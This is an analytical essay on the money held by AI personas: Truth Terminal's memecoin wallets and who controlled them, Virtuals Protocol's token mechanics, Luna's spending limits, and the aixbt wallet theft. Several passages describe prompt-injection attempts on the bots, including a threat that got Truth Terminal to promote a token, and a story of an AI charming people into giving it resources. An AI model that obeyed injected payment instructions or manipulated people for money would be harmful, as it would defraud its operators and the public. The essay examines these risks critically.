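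By December, Truth Terminal's holdings were reported to be worth around $40 million. Squiffs, in *Fartcoin is the Latest Truth Terminal Memecoin to Soar*, gives a total of $38 million and describes the main holdings. Traders had launched Fartcoin on 18 October after finding plans for it in the Infinite Backrooms transcripts. Early buyers sent some to the bot, which held 2% of the supply, worth $14.5 million. Its GOAT was worth $1.5 million, which fits the same 1.93 million tokens at about $0.76. The largest holding was Zerebro, the token of another AI persona. Squiffs doesn't give its value, but it must have been more than Fartcoin's $14.5 million and at most the $22 million that remains after subtracting Fartcoin and GOAT from the total.

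These numbers could change by millions within a few days. CoinGape's *Truth Terminal's Fartcoin Soars 62,400%, Hits $25M Holdings* values the Fartcoin alone at $25 million. The same article gives a market capitalisation of $873 million, which would make a 2% share worth only $17.5 million. But the price had just dropped by 22%, and a 2% share would have been worth about $22 million before the drop, so the headline probably used the earlier price. CoinGape also calls the tokens an "initial $40k investment", but the bot was given them.

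| Date | Estimate by | GOAT | Whole wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Arkham | $635,000 | $656,000 |
| 24 October 2024 | CryptoRank | not given | $3.9 million |
| 24 October 2024 | Unchained | $1.4 million | $9.4 million |
| 25 October 2024 | ChainCatcher | $1.35 million | about $22.5 million |
| December 2024 | Squiffs | $1.5 million | $38 million |
| Early 2025 | Walker | not given | $50 million or $66 million |

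Walker's feature gives both of the last two figures for the peak. The lower one is for the bot's "wallet" and the higher for its "holdings", so the higher figure may include a second wallet, but the discrepancy could also be a mistake.

I would read the $38 million as no more than an upper limit on what the bot's holdings could have raised, and probably well under half of it was available within a day. Nobody published the size of Fartcoin's pools that December. If they were about 2% of its market capitalisation, as GOAT's had been in October, selling all the bot's Fartcoin at once would have raised about $5 million. The GOAT might have added $1.3 million. Selling gradually could have raised much more, since both tokens traded on large exchanges and had plenty of buyers. In January 2025 the bot's side did sell much of the Fartcoin, in a private deal that CryptoRank says was meant to avoid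 crashing the market. The remaining $22 million, in Zerebro and hundreds of smaller coins, is harder to judge. Zerebro had real buyers, but the bot's holding was large enough to be difficult to sell. For the small coins, the share of the listed value that could be realised may have been closer to 2.5% than to 84%.

### What became of GOAT

GOAT peaked at $1.36 on 17 November 2024, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*, which put its market capitalisation at about $1.36 billion. By mid-December the token had lost over 40% of its value. Walker's feature put its market capitalisation at around $80 million in October 2025. The token kept falling through the winter, and in March 2026 CoinCheckup's *Goatseus Maximus* showed a price of $0.018, down from a high of $0.25 within the previous twelve months.

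*Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Trading Down 9.1% Over Last Week* (Edgeman, 2026) reported a price of $0.0123 on 25 June. That is close to the record low of $0.01162 in CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*, which leaves out the token's earliest trading. The token then partly recovered. CoinGecko put its market capitalisation at $14.1 million in August, and *Goatseus Maximus 1-Day Volume Reaches $3.04 Million (GOAT)* (Walen, 2026) put it at $19.5 million on 25 September, which is 58% above the June figure but still almost 99% below the peak.

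| Date | Price of GOAT | Market capitalisation | 1.93 million GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024, launch | $0.000004 | $4,000 | $8 |
| 15 October 2024 | $0.33 | $330 million | $635,000 |
| 20 October 2024 | $0.52 | $520 million | $1.0 million |
| 17 November 2024 | $1.36 | $1.36 billion | $2.6 million |
| October 2025 | $0.08 | $80 million | $155,000 |
| 25 June 2026 | $0.012 | $12.3 million | $24,000 |
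| 25 September 2026 | $0.019 | $19.5 million | $38,000 |

At the September price, the tokens that made Truth Terminal a millionaire would be worth less than Andreessen's bitcoin grant was when he sent it. In April 2026, CoinMarketCap counted 75,900 addresses holding GOAT, nearly four times as many as in the week of the viral post. Some people own several addresses, but many buyers evidently never sold all their tokens.

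### A machine that talked people out of their money?

The viral post came from an account known for alarming takes on AI. It described the episode as the start of a familiar disaster story, in which a model with a goal charms people into giving it resources and acting on its behalf, and no longer needs their help by the time anyone objects.

This reading has some merit, since these events would have been a fairly effective way for a model to get attention and money if it wanted them. In July the bot's account had proposed a token that only people who engaged with it enough could buy, and Squiffs reports that users then started "farming" interactions with it. The joke about Goatseus Maximus came hours before the token did. Once people owned GOAT, they had a financial reason to spread the bot's jokes. Ayrey makes this point in Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin*, where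 he says the coin "creates an extra incentive to spread a meme far and wide".

Sceptics replied that the story was about crypto and had very little to do with AI. They said people had coaxed the bot into saying silly things, and others had made coins based on them and sent it the coins for free. The bot had not created GOAT, earned its tokens by investing the grant, or planned anything. Protos credited Ayrey's storytelling and traders' ability to fool themselves.

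The sceptics have the stronger case that the bot had no plan to acquire resources, because it did not pursue them consistently. On 23 October its account complained that it had no autonomy because it had no wallet, and asked for help setting one up. Within minutes Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, offered to help. According to Unchained, the bot ignored the offer and asked Armstrong what species Russell was. Traders guessed that Russell was Armstrong's dog, and a token called RUSSELL went up. Ayrey's selection of posts weakens this evidence, since he may have passed over a duller reply that accepted the offer. Even so, the reply he chose looks like a model continuing a joke.

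The RUSSELL episode also shows why "very little about AI" is an overstatement. One odd question from the account was enough to move a price. Hayes bought GOAT because he believed an AI had launched it, and other holders sold when they suspected a human was writing the posts. The model could have these effects without a plan, but it had to be funny and strange enough that people wanted to believe in it, which a less capable model would not have managed.

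Lazar takes a position between the two. He denies that AIs acted without human involvement. A person made GOAT, and Ayrey was "the agent's agent", who acted for the bot after consulting it. Strangers who tried to trick the bot into transferring its funds were therefore wasting their time. But Lazar also thinks GOAT rose partly because Fi, Truth Terminal and the coin-promoting bots triggered one another. He sees this as an early sign of an economy that includes AI agents, and worries more about interactions among many agents than about any single one. He compares the likely results to the flash crashes that followed the arrival of high-speed trading programs.

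The causal claim is the weak part of Lazar's argument. Nobody has separated bots' purchases from people's, and the doubling on 15 October happened at least partly because people misread a viral post and passed the story on. As a forecast, though, the argument doesn't depend on how much of the activity in October 2024 was automated. It requires only that such interactions are possible and that later agents will be able to act without someone like Ayrey as an intermediary.

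Kevin Munger, a political scientist whom Walker interviewed, said that Truth Terminal, as an art project, points to how people will soon use these tools "to convince people to send their owners money." In his account, the machine is as persuasive as in the disaster story, but it serves its owner's motives and has no ambitions of its own.

### An experiment with real donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. The first three measured opinions on British political questions. The fourth measured donations, testing whether a language model can persuade strangers to part with money.

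For that experiment, the researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win prizes for doing well. They competed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to chat by text with a canvasser, with Claude, or, as a control, with an AI about a neutral topic. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. The typical conversation about the charity lasted ten minutes. Afterwards, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children.

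Participants who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude was thus about three times as effective as professionals working for a cause they knew well. It persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

Nobody can rerun October 2024 without Truth Terminal, so one can't say how much of the money the bot's words attracted and how much came from Andreessen's fame or the general mania for memecoins. Random assignment let this experiment show that text from a model, with no celebrity or token attached, caused people to give away money they would otherwise have kept.

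The experiment is not evidence that Truth Terminal did the same. Claude was following the researchers' instructions on behalf of a charity, and the experiment did not test whether a model would seek money for itself. This fits Munger's version of the worry better than the viral post's. The method of persuasion was different too. In the experiments on political opinions, the AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, and its advantage over trained debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to human speed and length. Truth Terminal broadcast jokes to a crowd, and its followers liked it because it was an AI, whereas the participants in the experiment did not know that their partner was one.

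The givers' motives differ most. A participant who gave 50 pence to Save the Children got nothing back. The makers of PlanetAI and SCOOP sent tokens that had cost them little, hoping that a mention from the bot would raise the value of the tokens they kept. Andreessen is a closer parallel because he gave real money and asked for nothing, but $50,000 from a billionaire who enjoyed the bot's jokes is very different from part of a £1 bonus. The researchers warn that larger or repeated donations might have different results. When they gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could not detect that those who had talked to Claude gave more of it than the others.

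## Who controlled Truth Terminal's wallets

By his own account, Ayrey controlled the bot's wallet in October 2024. He posted disclosures on X on 21 October, the day after the bot became a millionaire on paper. IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* quotes him as saying that the wallet "is managed by me" and would pass to a "trust or similar" legal entity designed to meet the bot's needs. He promised to leave its token holdings unchanged until he had a "transparent governance process" in place. IQ.wiki took the text from ChainCatcher, where it had probably been translated into Chinese and back, so the exact wording of the promise is uncertain.

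He also disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT that other people had given him. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* adds that he had given some of his gifts to friends and AI researchers. He had not traded since the hype began, because he knew too much about how the project worked and thought trading would be unfair. His tokens were worth around $540,000 at that week's price of about $0.43. Four days later, Lazar put them at more than $800,000.

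Ayrey saw the account's posts before anyone else and chose which to publish, and a single odd question from the account had already moved a small token's price. Someone in his position could buy a token, approve a post that mentioned it, and sell to the people who read the post. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* reports that he pledged not to trade on what he knew, and that he planned a roadmap, a research paper and an artist's statement. Followers could check the pledge only by watching the addresses they knew were his, so they could have missed trades from any he kept private.

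Other people already treated both wallets as Ayrey's. Blockworks put "whatever Ayrey owns" at about 0.3% of GOAT's supply, spread between his own wallet and the bot's. That matches the combined total of his 1.25 million tokens and the bot's 1.93 million. When Brian Armstrong of Coinbase offered the bot a new wallet, he hinted that its creator entirely controlled its existing one, according to CoinGape.

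In another post from 21 October, which IQ.wiki also quotes, Ayrey noted "a strong pull" towards letting the bot make transactions on the blockchain, which implies that it could not yet do so. He was in no hurry to allow it, and called such transactions the least interesting part of the project.

### Why nobody could talk the bot into paying

Many people still tried to get the tokens. Lazar reports repeated attempts at prompt injection, which means giving a model text that it will treat as an instruction. A stranger could do this with a reply or a private message. If it worked, the model would write that it was sending its tokens to the stranger's address.

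The tokens would not then move, because Ayrey's software had a command for posting on X but none for signing a payment. The stranger would have had to persuade Ayrey to sign the payment himself, and Lazar notes that prompt injection presumably would not work on Ayrey.

The same tricks did work on the bot's posts. Pirate Wires reports that the bot once tweeted about a token after an account threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. Whoever made the threat got free advertising to a very large audience without access to the wallet. The wallet had been safe because the bot's text could not move money without a person's involvement. The same person also handled the posts, but he let some of the begging through. Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced the bot's interactions with crypto accounts.

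Lazar doubts that this protection will last once agents can act directly. Developers train chatbots by rating what the chatbots write, which works fairly well for systems that only write. An agent that makes payments faces situations the training did not cover, and Lazar cites research suggesting that agents are more easily manipulated by injected instructions than the models they are built on. If Ayrey had given in to the "strong pull" in October, the bathtub threat might have led the bot to send money as well as post a tweet.

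### The October 2024 hack

The attack that succeeded used Ayrey's phone number. On 29 October 2024, Thuo (2024) reported in *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token* that hackers had taken over Ayrey's own X account through a SIM swap. In a SIM swap, the attacker gets a mobile carrier to move the victim's number to a SIM card in the attacker's phone. The attacker then receives any password-reset codes that websites send to that number by text message.

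The hackers used the account to promote a token called IB, named after Ayrey's Infinite Backrooms website. Its market capitalisation reached $25 million before the price fell by 98%. The hackers made about $600,000, or 2.4% of the peak market capitalisation.

An operator could sell a token to his own followers and then blame a hacker, so it matters whether the hack was real. The best evidence that it was is that Ayrey was one of several victims. On 27 November ZachXBT, an investigator who traces funds on public ledgers, published a thread linking the attack to others. ChainCatcher's *ZachXBT's latest investigation* lists McDonald's, the singer Usher, the rapper Wiz Khalifa, the owner of Kabosu (the dog in the Doge meme) and the memecoin SPX 6900 as other victims. The earliest attack it describes was on 21 August, when someone broke into McDonald's Instagram account and promoted a token called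 GRIMACE. The thefts totalled about $3.5 million.

ZachXBT accused a former professional Fortnite player known as Serpent of running the scheme and gambling away the proceeds in casinos. The following March, Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the hacker was "some dude in Australia" who was losing the money in online casinos. This is weak corroboration, since Ayrey could have got it from ZachXBT's thread. But even if ZachXBT named the wrong person, Ayrey could have staged his own hack only if he also had some part in the attacks on McDonald's and Usher, or if ZachXBT was wrong to connect them.

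Ayrey also had little to gain from faking the hack. His own GOAT was worth more than the hackers' entire takings, and its price depended on people trusting him. He also managed a wallet holding several million dollars' worth of other tokens.

The Defiant's *Fortnite Player Gambles Away $3.5M From Memecoin Rug Pulls* describes the method as withdrawing liquidity from the exchanges where the tokens traded. This common scam doesn't fit Pump.fun well, because a token's creator there does not own its liquidity pool. ChainCatcher calls GRIMACE a "bundled" coin, which usually means the creator bought much of the supply through several wallets at launch. If IB worked the same way, the hackers bought cheaply on the bonding curve and sold to Ayrey's followers after the post.

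The attackers evidently did not get the key to the bot's wallet, since Squiffs' figures in December still matched the original 1.93 million GOAT. A SIM swap lets an attacker reset passwords through the victim's phone number, but a private key can't be reset. The attackers could have got the key if Ayrey had kept a copy in an online account that his phone number unlocked.

### The move to new addresses

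By January 2025 someone had moved the bot's tokens. Vasileva, in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, describes a "new treasury" with more than 500 kinds of memecoin and reports that the original wallet had sent its Fartcoin to a new address. According to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus*, an earlier announcement of a treasury migration had worried traders. Their worry was reasonable, because a large transfer out of a famous address often comes just before a sale.

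A transfer of this kind is also the only reliable way to change who has custody, because nobody can change the key that belongs to an address. If Ayrey had given a foundation a copy of the old key, he would still have had his own copy and could have emptied the wallet at any time. To give up control, he would have had to send the tokens to a new address whose key someone else had generated and never showed him.

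The migration fits this procedure, but it equally fits Ayrey moving his keys somewhere safer after losing control of his phone number, in which case he may have held the new key as well. The ledger would show the same transfer either way. A multi-signature wallet would be better evidence of shared control, and anyone can check whether a Solana address belongs to one, but neither Vasileva nor CoinGape mentions one.

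### The Fartcoin sale

On 23 January 2025 Ayrey announced that the bot had sold most of its Fartcoin. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) summarises his post. He and the bot's "financial committee" had discussed in early January how to manage the wallets without disturbing the market. They then accepted an anonymous buyer's offer and completed the sale around noon on 21 January. The deal was over-the-counter, meaning the tokens went directly to the buyer rather than through a pool or an exchange.

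Vasileva puts the amount at 15 million Fartcoin, and Jacob (2025), in *FARTCOIN Crashes After $25M Sell-Off, Trust in Terminal of Truths Shaken*, values the sale at $25 million. These figures imply about $1.67 a token, but the $25 million may be the market value that day rather than the price the buyer paid, since large private sales usually carry a discount.

The buyer agreed not to sell in a way that would move the market. Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*, quotes Ayrey's condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". From outside, it's hard to see how anyone could enforce this against an anonymous buyer. Ayrey presumably knew more about the buyer than he told the public.

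The bot's side kept about 5.1 million Fartcoin, worth $7.4 million at $1.45 each. Vasileva values the remaining portfolio at $43 million, but more than $25 million of that was in BORI, a token received as a gift. According to the article, the owner could not readily sell such gifts without "essentially killing the projects". So the Fartcoin deal may well have raised more cash than selling everything left in the treasury could have.

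Ayrey said the foundation could now use the money to hire staff, make grants and buy equipment such as graphics chips. Some of the proceeds had already gone into more GOAT, which he intended the bot to hold for the long term.

Traders may have spotted part of that purchase. CoinGape reports that a large holder swapped 902,374 Fartcoin for 3.07 million GOAT, and Vasileva writes that many people suspected a link to Truth Terminal. The amounts are consistent with a link. Adding 3.07 million to the bot's original 1.93 million gives 5 million, or 0.5% of GOAT's supply, and Vasileva gives the bot's holding as around 0.5%. But the link is less likely because the swap came soon after the announcement, and Ayrey's post described the GOAT purchases as already made.

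The private sale avoided a crash on the day, but the news still moved prices. Within 24 hours, Fartcoin fell by more than 16% and GOAT rose by about as much. The wider crypto market was also falling, so the announcement probably caused only part of Fartcoin's drop, but it is the more likely cause of GOAT's rise. CoinGape credits that rise partly to Ayrey's further pledge to donate his own GOAT to the bot when circumstances allowed.

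The sale turned out to be very well timed. *What Is Fartcoin?* (Rabbit, 2026) reports that the token has fallen 92% from its peak of $2.48, which puts it at about $0.20. The table applies that price and GOAT's September 2026 price to the January 2025 amounts, assuming nobody has sold since.

| Tokens | Value in January 2025 | Value at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million Fartcoin, sold | $25 million | $3 million |
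| 5.1 million Fartcoin, kept | $7.4 million | $1 million |
| 5 million GOAT, kept | $1.6 million | $98,000 |
| Ayrey's 1.25 million GOAT | $395,000 | $24,000 |

If the anonymous buyer paid close to the market price and honoured the condition to hold, they have lost about $22 million. Most of the other people who lost money on Fartcoin bought it from strangers and had no dealings with Ayrey, though many had heard of it because of posts he approved. Pirate Wires was "pretty sure" in March 2025 that Ayrey had become a millionaire. His disclosed 1.25 million GOAT tokens were worth $1.7 million in November 2024, but he would have had to break his word and sell them to become a millionaire that way.

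### Did the sale break the October promise?

Ayrey had promised to leave the bot's holdings alone until a transparent governance process was in place. By the time of the sale he had a foundation and a committee, so some process existed, but both were weeks old at most. The committee's first known decision was to sell three quarters of the bot's most valuable liquid asset.

Ayrey followed a process for the sale, as he had promised, but on the public evidence it was less transparent than he said it would be. Reports of his post do not identify the buyer or the committee members or give the price, and followers learned of the sale two days after it happened. Some of this secrecy is defensible, because if Ayrey had announced the plan beforehand, traders would have sold first and the bot would have received less. But once the money had arrived, publishing the price and the approvers' names would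 have done little harm to the market.

Some holders also felt cheated because donors had counted on the bot never selling, just as people who sent dog-themed coins to Vitalik Buterin had counted on him to keep them. Jacob reports that the sale shook their trust. Vasileva concludes that AI agents "are not guaranteed to be long-term dedicated holders", since people control all the agents' wallets and can sell any gift. Ayrey had promised to wait before selling Fartcoin, but never to hold it forever.

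### The foundation and its council

Lazar reported in October that Ayrey planned to give the bot legal authority over its wallet. In January, Ayrey instead announced a foundation that would hold all the wallets and intellectual property associated with Truth Terminal on the bot's behalf. According to CoinGape, he had been working since November on a legal structure that could act as the bot's proxy and on the lowest-risk way of assigning custody of the tokens to it. Pirate Wires reports that the foundation lets the AI enter into contracts with the help of human custodians.

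Vasileva reports that lawyers also looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with an outsized tax bill based on their paper value. A tax authority that valued $43 million of memecoins at their last traded prices could have demanded more than anyone could raise by selling them. This concern implies that the lawyers thought the authorities might treat the tokens as Ayrey's.

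Ayrey also assembled a council of "highly ethical humans", in CoinGape's paraphrase, to serve as the bot's "agents, advocates, and training data". The phrase "training data" suggests that the bot would learn from its conversations with the council, so the people who look after its money would also help shape what it says about money. Neither CoinGape nor ChainCatcher names the members or explains who appoints them, whether they can outvote Ayrey, or how many of them must agree to move funds. Ayrey said that a sustainable council structure was still work for the future.

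He described the arrangement as a kind of guardianship or conservatorship, in which one person manages the affairs of someone who cannot manage their own. It was meant to last until he found something better, and the final aim was to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. The reports give no date for this and no test the bot would have to pass.

Ayrey continued to run the model after the foundation was set up. In the spring of 2025 he was still deciding what it could post, and he told Pirate Wires that there was "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet". His research lab, Upward Spiral, was working on the bot's values through further training and hosted a forum where people interested in AI consciousness, child development and dreams could talk with the bot. Ayrey could also switch it off, and routinely did in the early days. He told Agnew that the model had produced a complaint about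 his turning it off "when you finish playing with me". If the foundation really owns the intellectual property, it could in principle take the persona away from him, but only if council members were willing to act against the man who chose them.

### Consultation without the key

Ayrey maintains that he and the model influenced each other. The model's jokes won him over, and he consulted it before letting it endorse GOAT. The foundation's stated purpose is to help the model achieve its current objectives. Lazar accepts something like this when he calls Ayrey "the agent's agent". On this view, Ayrey holds the key on the model's behalf.

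Truth Terminal cannot take the wallet key from Ayrey or the foundation if they ignore its instructions, whereas an employer can cancel an employee's company card. The model also cannot find out whether they followed its instructions unless somebody includes that information in its input.

Cases where Ayrey and the model disagreed help show whether he merely consulted it or let it control the wallet. Pirate Wires reports that by March 2025 the model was repeatedly offering to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. If its stated wishes governed the wallet, the money should have gone to him. The article treats the offers as a sign of the model's new sweetness and gives no hint that he accepted. He deserves some credit for that, since a less scrupulous operator could have taken the money and cited the model's consent. But it means Ayrey was overriding what the model wrote and acting on his own idea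 of what was good for it.

That is how a guardian behaves, and it fits his description of the model to Agnew as something that talks like a teenage boy but "reasons like a toddler". A guardian wouldn't let a toddler give away an inheritance. But a guardian can mean well and still have all the control, and most toddlers have a court or a relative who can step in.

Ayrey also has more influence over the model's answers than an assistant has over an employer's instructions. He trained it on his own chats, and his lab, Upward Spiral, went on training it. He warned Agnew that people who talk to language models "don't realize they're speaking to a mirror of sorts", which applies to him more than to anyone. If the lab trains the model to be generous and the model then offers him its money, the offer is poor evidence of a wish that he did not help create.

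Repeated sampling makes the problem worse because the model's answer can change between runs. If the model approves of a payment in only one run out of five, an operator who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one approval to show the public. Ayrey's comparison of branches before the GOAT endorsement was a much better method. It would be even more convincing if he fixed the question and the number of runs in advance and published every answer.

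The Fartcoin sale was the biggest known decision about the bot's money. Accounts of it describe a discussion between Ayrey and the committee but do not mention anyone asking the model. Someone may have, since Ayrey clearly enjoys asking it questions, but the sale could have gone ahead in the same way without the model.

I would therefore call the model an influence on the people who control the wallets. That influence probably explains why Ayrey set up a foundation instead of keeping the tokens. It may matter again, because Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he hopes the bot will grow out of its teenage years, choose to become an investor and sit on his board. The money would then move from the foundation to a company he runs, on the advice of a model that the company trained.

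## Virtuals Protocol: tokens sold with an agent attached

Truth Terminal had been posting for almost four months before a stranger made GOAT. Virtuals Protocol, a launchpad on Coinbase's Base blockchain, offered an agent and its token as a package, and told token buyers they would co-own the agent.

The company began in 2021 as PathDAO, a guild that invested in blockchain games. In TechFlow's *Exclusive Interview with Virtuals Protocol Co-founder* (2024), Wee Kee recalls that the guild raised $16 million at a valuation of $600 million, which later fell to $6 million. After failed experiments with a dating app and clothes with chips in them, the founders moved into AI characters for games and TikTok. They opened the agent launchpad in October 2024, the month GOAT took off.

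### What a launch created

Creating an agent token cost 100 VIRTUAL, the platform's own currency, or about $150 at the price used in a guide by Pear by Virtuals, one of the projects on the platform. The launchpad then sold the new token along a price curve like Pump.fun's, except that buyers paid in VIRTUAL. Anyone with dollars had to buy VIRTUAL first, so every launch added to the demand for it. Wee Kee said many people had thought this foolish, but he reasoned that Ethereum and Solana owe their high valuations largely to being the coins that everything on their networks trades against. Because agent tokens were priced in VIRTUAL, a fall in VIRTUAL also lowered the dollar price of every agent token, whatever the agents were doing.

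Pear's guide gives enough numbers to reconstruct the curve. A creator who spent 2,000 VIRTUAL on the first purchase got 24.8% of the supply. After a 1% fee, 1,980 VIRTUAL reached the curve. Under the constant-product rule, the buyer's share is 1,980/(S + 1,980), where S is the fictitious stock of VIRTUAL at the start, so S must have been about 6,000. The token graduated once the curve had taken in 42,000 VIRTUAL, which brought its stock to 48,000, including the fictitious 6,000. That was eight times the starting amount, so an eighth of the tokens remained on the curve and the price had risen 64-fold, compared with less than fifteenfold on Pump.fun.

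If the new pool opened with those 42,000 VIRTUAL and the unsold eighth of the supply, a creator who then sold the whole 24.8% would get about 27,900 VIRTUAL. That is fourteen times what the creator spent and two thirds of the VIRTUAL in the pool. Binance's *What Is the Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)?* describes these launches as having no insider allocation, but this is true only in the sense that insiders had to pay for their tokens. In a launch guide, Virtuals Protocol told creators to buy the supply they needed, then tell friends and investors, before announcing the token on X.

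After graduation, the platform locked the pool for ten years. The lock stops the creator from withdrawing the pool's money, but not from selling tokens into the pool.

Code4rena's *Virtuals Protocol Findings & Analysis Report* (2025) reproduces the code of the contracts that set up an agent. Independent researchers had searched this code for flaws in a paid contest. A single function creates the token, its pool, a voting token, a voting body, a unique token (NFT) that represents the agent, and a wallet bound to that NFT. It then stakes, or locks up, the receipts for the pool's money in exchange for votes. None of these steps creates or starts a language model. The software that acted as the agent ran on somebody's server, and no contract obliged that person to keep it running.

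Whoever holds the NFT controls the wallet bound to it, according to *Virtual Protocol, create co-ownership AI agents* (2024), which reproduces the platform's documentation. The audited code sends the NFT to an address called the vault and records the creator only as the "founder". This vault is presumably the "protocol-owned vault" that the documentation places above all the agents. If so, the platform could direct the wallet that its documents call the agent's own. An earlier audit by PeckShield (2024) listed a "Trust Issue of Admin Keys" among its findings.

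### Where $100 of trading went

Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2026* checked the fee rules against Virtuals' documents on 7 October 2026. Under those rules, someone who spent $100 on an established agent token paid a $1 fee. The token's creator normally received 70 cents of it and the Virtuals treasury received 30 cents. The other $99 was converted to VIRTUAL and went into the pool, where it could be paid out to people selling the token. None of the $100 went to the token's existing holders. The agent's wallet received money only if the creator had directed the 70 cents there.

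The published totals fit this split. In the 30 days before Coin Bureau's check, users paid $529,198 in fees and the treasury kept $159,883, or 30.2%.

To deter bots that buy the instant a token launches, creators can switch on a tax that starts at 99% and falls to 1% over as long as 98 minutes. Anyone who spends $100 at the start pays $99 in tax and gets $1 worth of tokens. According to Blockworks' *Virtuals*, the platform uses the tax to buy more of the same token, which it sends to the team's wallet in instalments over the following year.

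In late 2024 the rules had been more favorable to the agents, at least on paper. Blockworks notes that Virtuals kept the fee on the curve, but co-founder Jansen Teng said in Cerebral Valley's *Virtuals is building the co-ownership layer for AI agents* (2024) that the fee after graduation went "directly to the agent's wallet". Alea Research's *Spotlight* describes a plan that replaced this rule a few months later. It gave half the fee to the agent's subDAO, a voting body with its own wallet, and a fifth to affiliates such as trading sites.

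| Rules in force or announced | Creator | Agent's wallet or subDAO | Affiliates | Virtuals treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | $1.00 | – | – |
| Early 2025 | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.20 | – |
| October 2026 | $0.70 | – | – | $0.30 |

*Division of the $1 fee on $100 of trading after graduation*

Teng said in December 2024 that the platform had earned close to $35 million and that the agents themselves owned almost 80% of it. Alea Research reports that nearly 13 million VIRTUAL had built up from fees after graduation, and that Virtuals decided to spend it on agent tokens over 30 days. In April 2025 Virtuals changed the rules again and, according to Bit2Me News' *Virtual protocol*, returned the fees still in subDAO wallets to active developers. An owner normally has a say in where its money goes, but Virtuals made and announced both decisions itself, which suggests that the agents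 did not own the money.

### Luna's allowance

Luna was the platform's first agent and its best advertisement. It started as an animated singer on TikTok, where Wee Kee said it was gaining about 5,000 followers and earning about $200 a day before it had a token. According to Solana Compass, Luna took control of its own X account on 21 October 2024 and first paid followers on 26 October. Four Pillars says no human intervened in its posts and replies on X.

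In a Bankless podcast episode, published in translation as TechFlow's *Dialogue Virtuals Co-founder* (2025), Teng explained how the software worked. The team gave Luna a goal of 100,000 followers and a list of permitted actions, such as posting, making payments and messaging other agents. One call to a language model turned the goal into a plan, and another broke the plan into actions from the list. The software then carried out the actions and stored the results for the next round of planning.

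The payments were small. Followers got $10 for interacting with the account, and one who had engaged with every reply got $1,000. Another $500 funded a graffiti challenge in which seven people around the world painted Luna on walls and posted the videos. Teng credited the challenge with about 200 new followers, or $2.50 each, which is a plausible price for advertising.

Luna paid another agent, STIX, $1 for a picture, which Teng thought was very likely the first such trade between agents. This was the most celebrated payment, but the team staged it more than the others. The developers had deliberately restricted Luna's ability to make images so that its software would have to buy them. The trade showed that two programs could agree on a price and exchange money for a service.

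Teng's descriptions of Luna's financial freedom changed within a week. Cerebral Valley published his statement that "agents control their funds freely" on 20 December 2024. On the podcast, released four days later, he said agents did not fully control their wallets. Their income went into one wallet, and they could spend only from a smaller "active wallet" that usually held $5,000 to $10,000, because the team was uneasy about letting software manage more. Payments to other agents went through automatically. An agent could also start a payment to a person, but a developer had to approve it.

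The podcast account is more credible because it is less flattering to the product and much more specific. It leaves some doubt about the October tips. In the translation, Teng says first that developers "can intervene" and then that humans "need to approve", and he doesn't say when the rule began. Someone probably approved the $1,000, but perhaps nobody approved each $10 tip.

The people who could override Luna worked for Virtuals. Wee Kee said that a dedicated group inside the company, with its own technical and marketing staff, ran the persona. This group set Luna's goal and the list of actions it could take. The company had already paused Luna's TikTok operation because TikTok kept limiting its reach. Luna's software had more control over money than Truth Terminal's, which had no command for making a payment, but it could spend only small sums, and staff had to approve every payment to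 an outsider.

### The theft from aixbt

Aixbt, a persona that commented on crypto markets, became one of the most popular agents on Virtuals, but Virtuals did not run it. Its operator used the name 0rxbt. Wee Kee said in November 2024 that he had first heard of aixbt the week before and didn't know who was behind it. Anyone who held enough aixbt tokens could use the AIXBT Terminal, a market-analysis service.

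On 18 March 2025 a thief took about 55 ether from one of aixbt's wallets. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* puts the loss at 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) and the OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) round both numbers down.

According to the operator, someone got into the dashboard that the team used to control the bot at 2 a.m. UTC and queued two fraudulent prompts, and the software responded by sending the ether. 0rxbt said that the theft was "not a result of agent manipulation" and that it had not touched the core systems. The team paused the dashboard, moved to new servers and replaced the keys. The bot's account posted that the "simu wallet was cooked", meaning a simulation wallet for building model portfolios, though it held real ether.

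The Block was less sure what had happened. It suggested that the attacker had persuaded the bot to pay through a series of posts on X, much as strangers had tried to trick Truth Terminal. 0rxbt had a motive to deny this, because people bought the token believing the bot was clever, and they might stop believing it if a stranger had talked the bot into giving away $100,000. But admitting that the control panel had been left open was embarrassing too. New servers and keys are also a natural response to a break-in, and would have done little to stop the model from being tricked again. The operator's version is therefore more likely, although nobody has published a detailed technical account.

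According to that version, the thief never needed the private key. The bot's software could already sign payments, and it treated text from the dashboard as its operator's instructions, so anyone who could type into the dashboard could direct its payments. Normally that was 0rxbt's team, but for a short time that night it was the thief. The model may have worked exactly as designed even then, because it had no way to distinguish the thief from the team.

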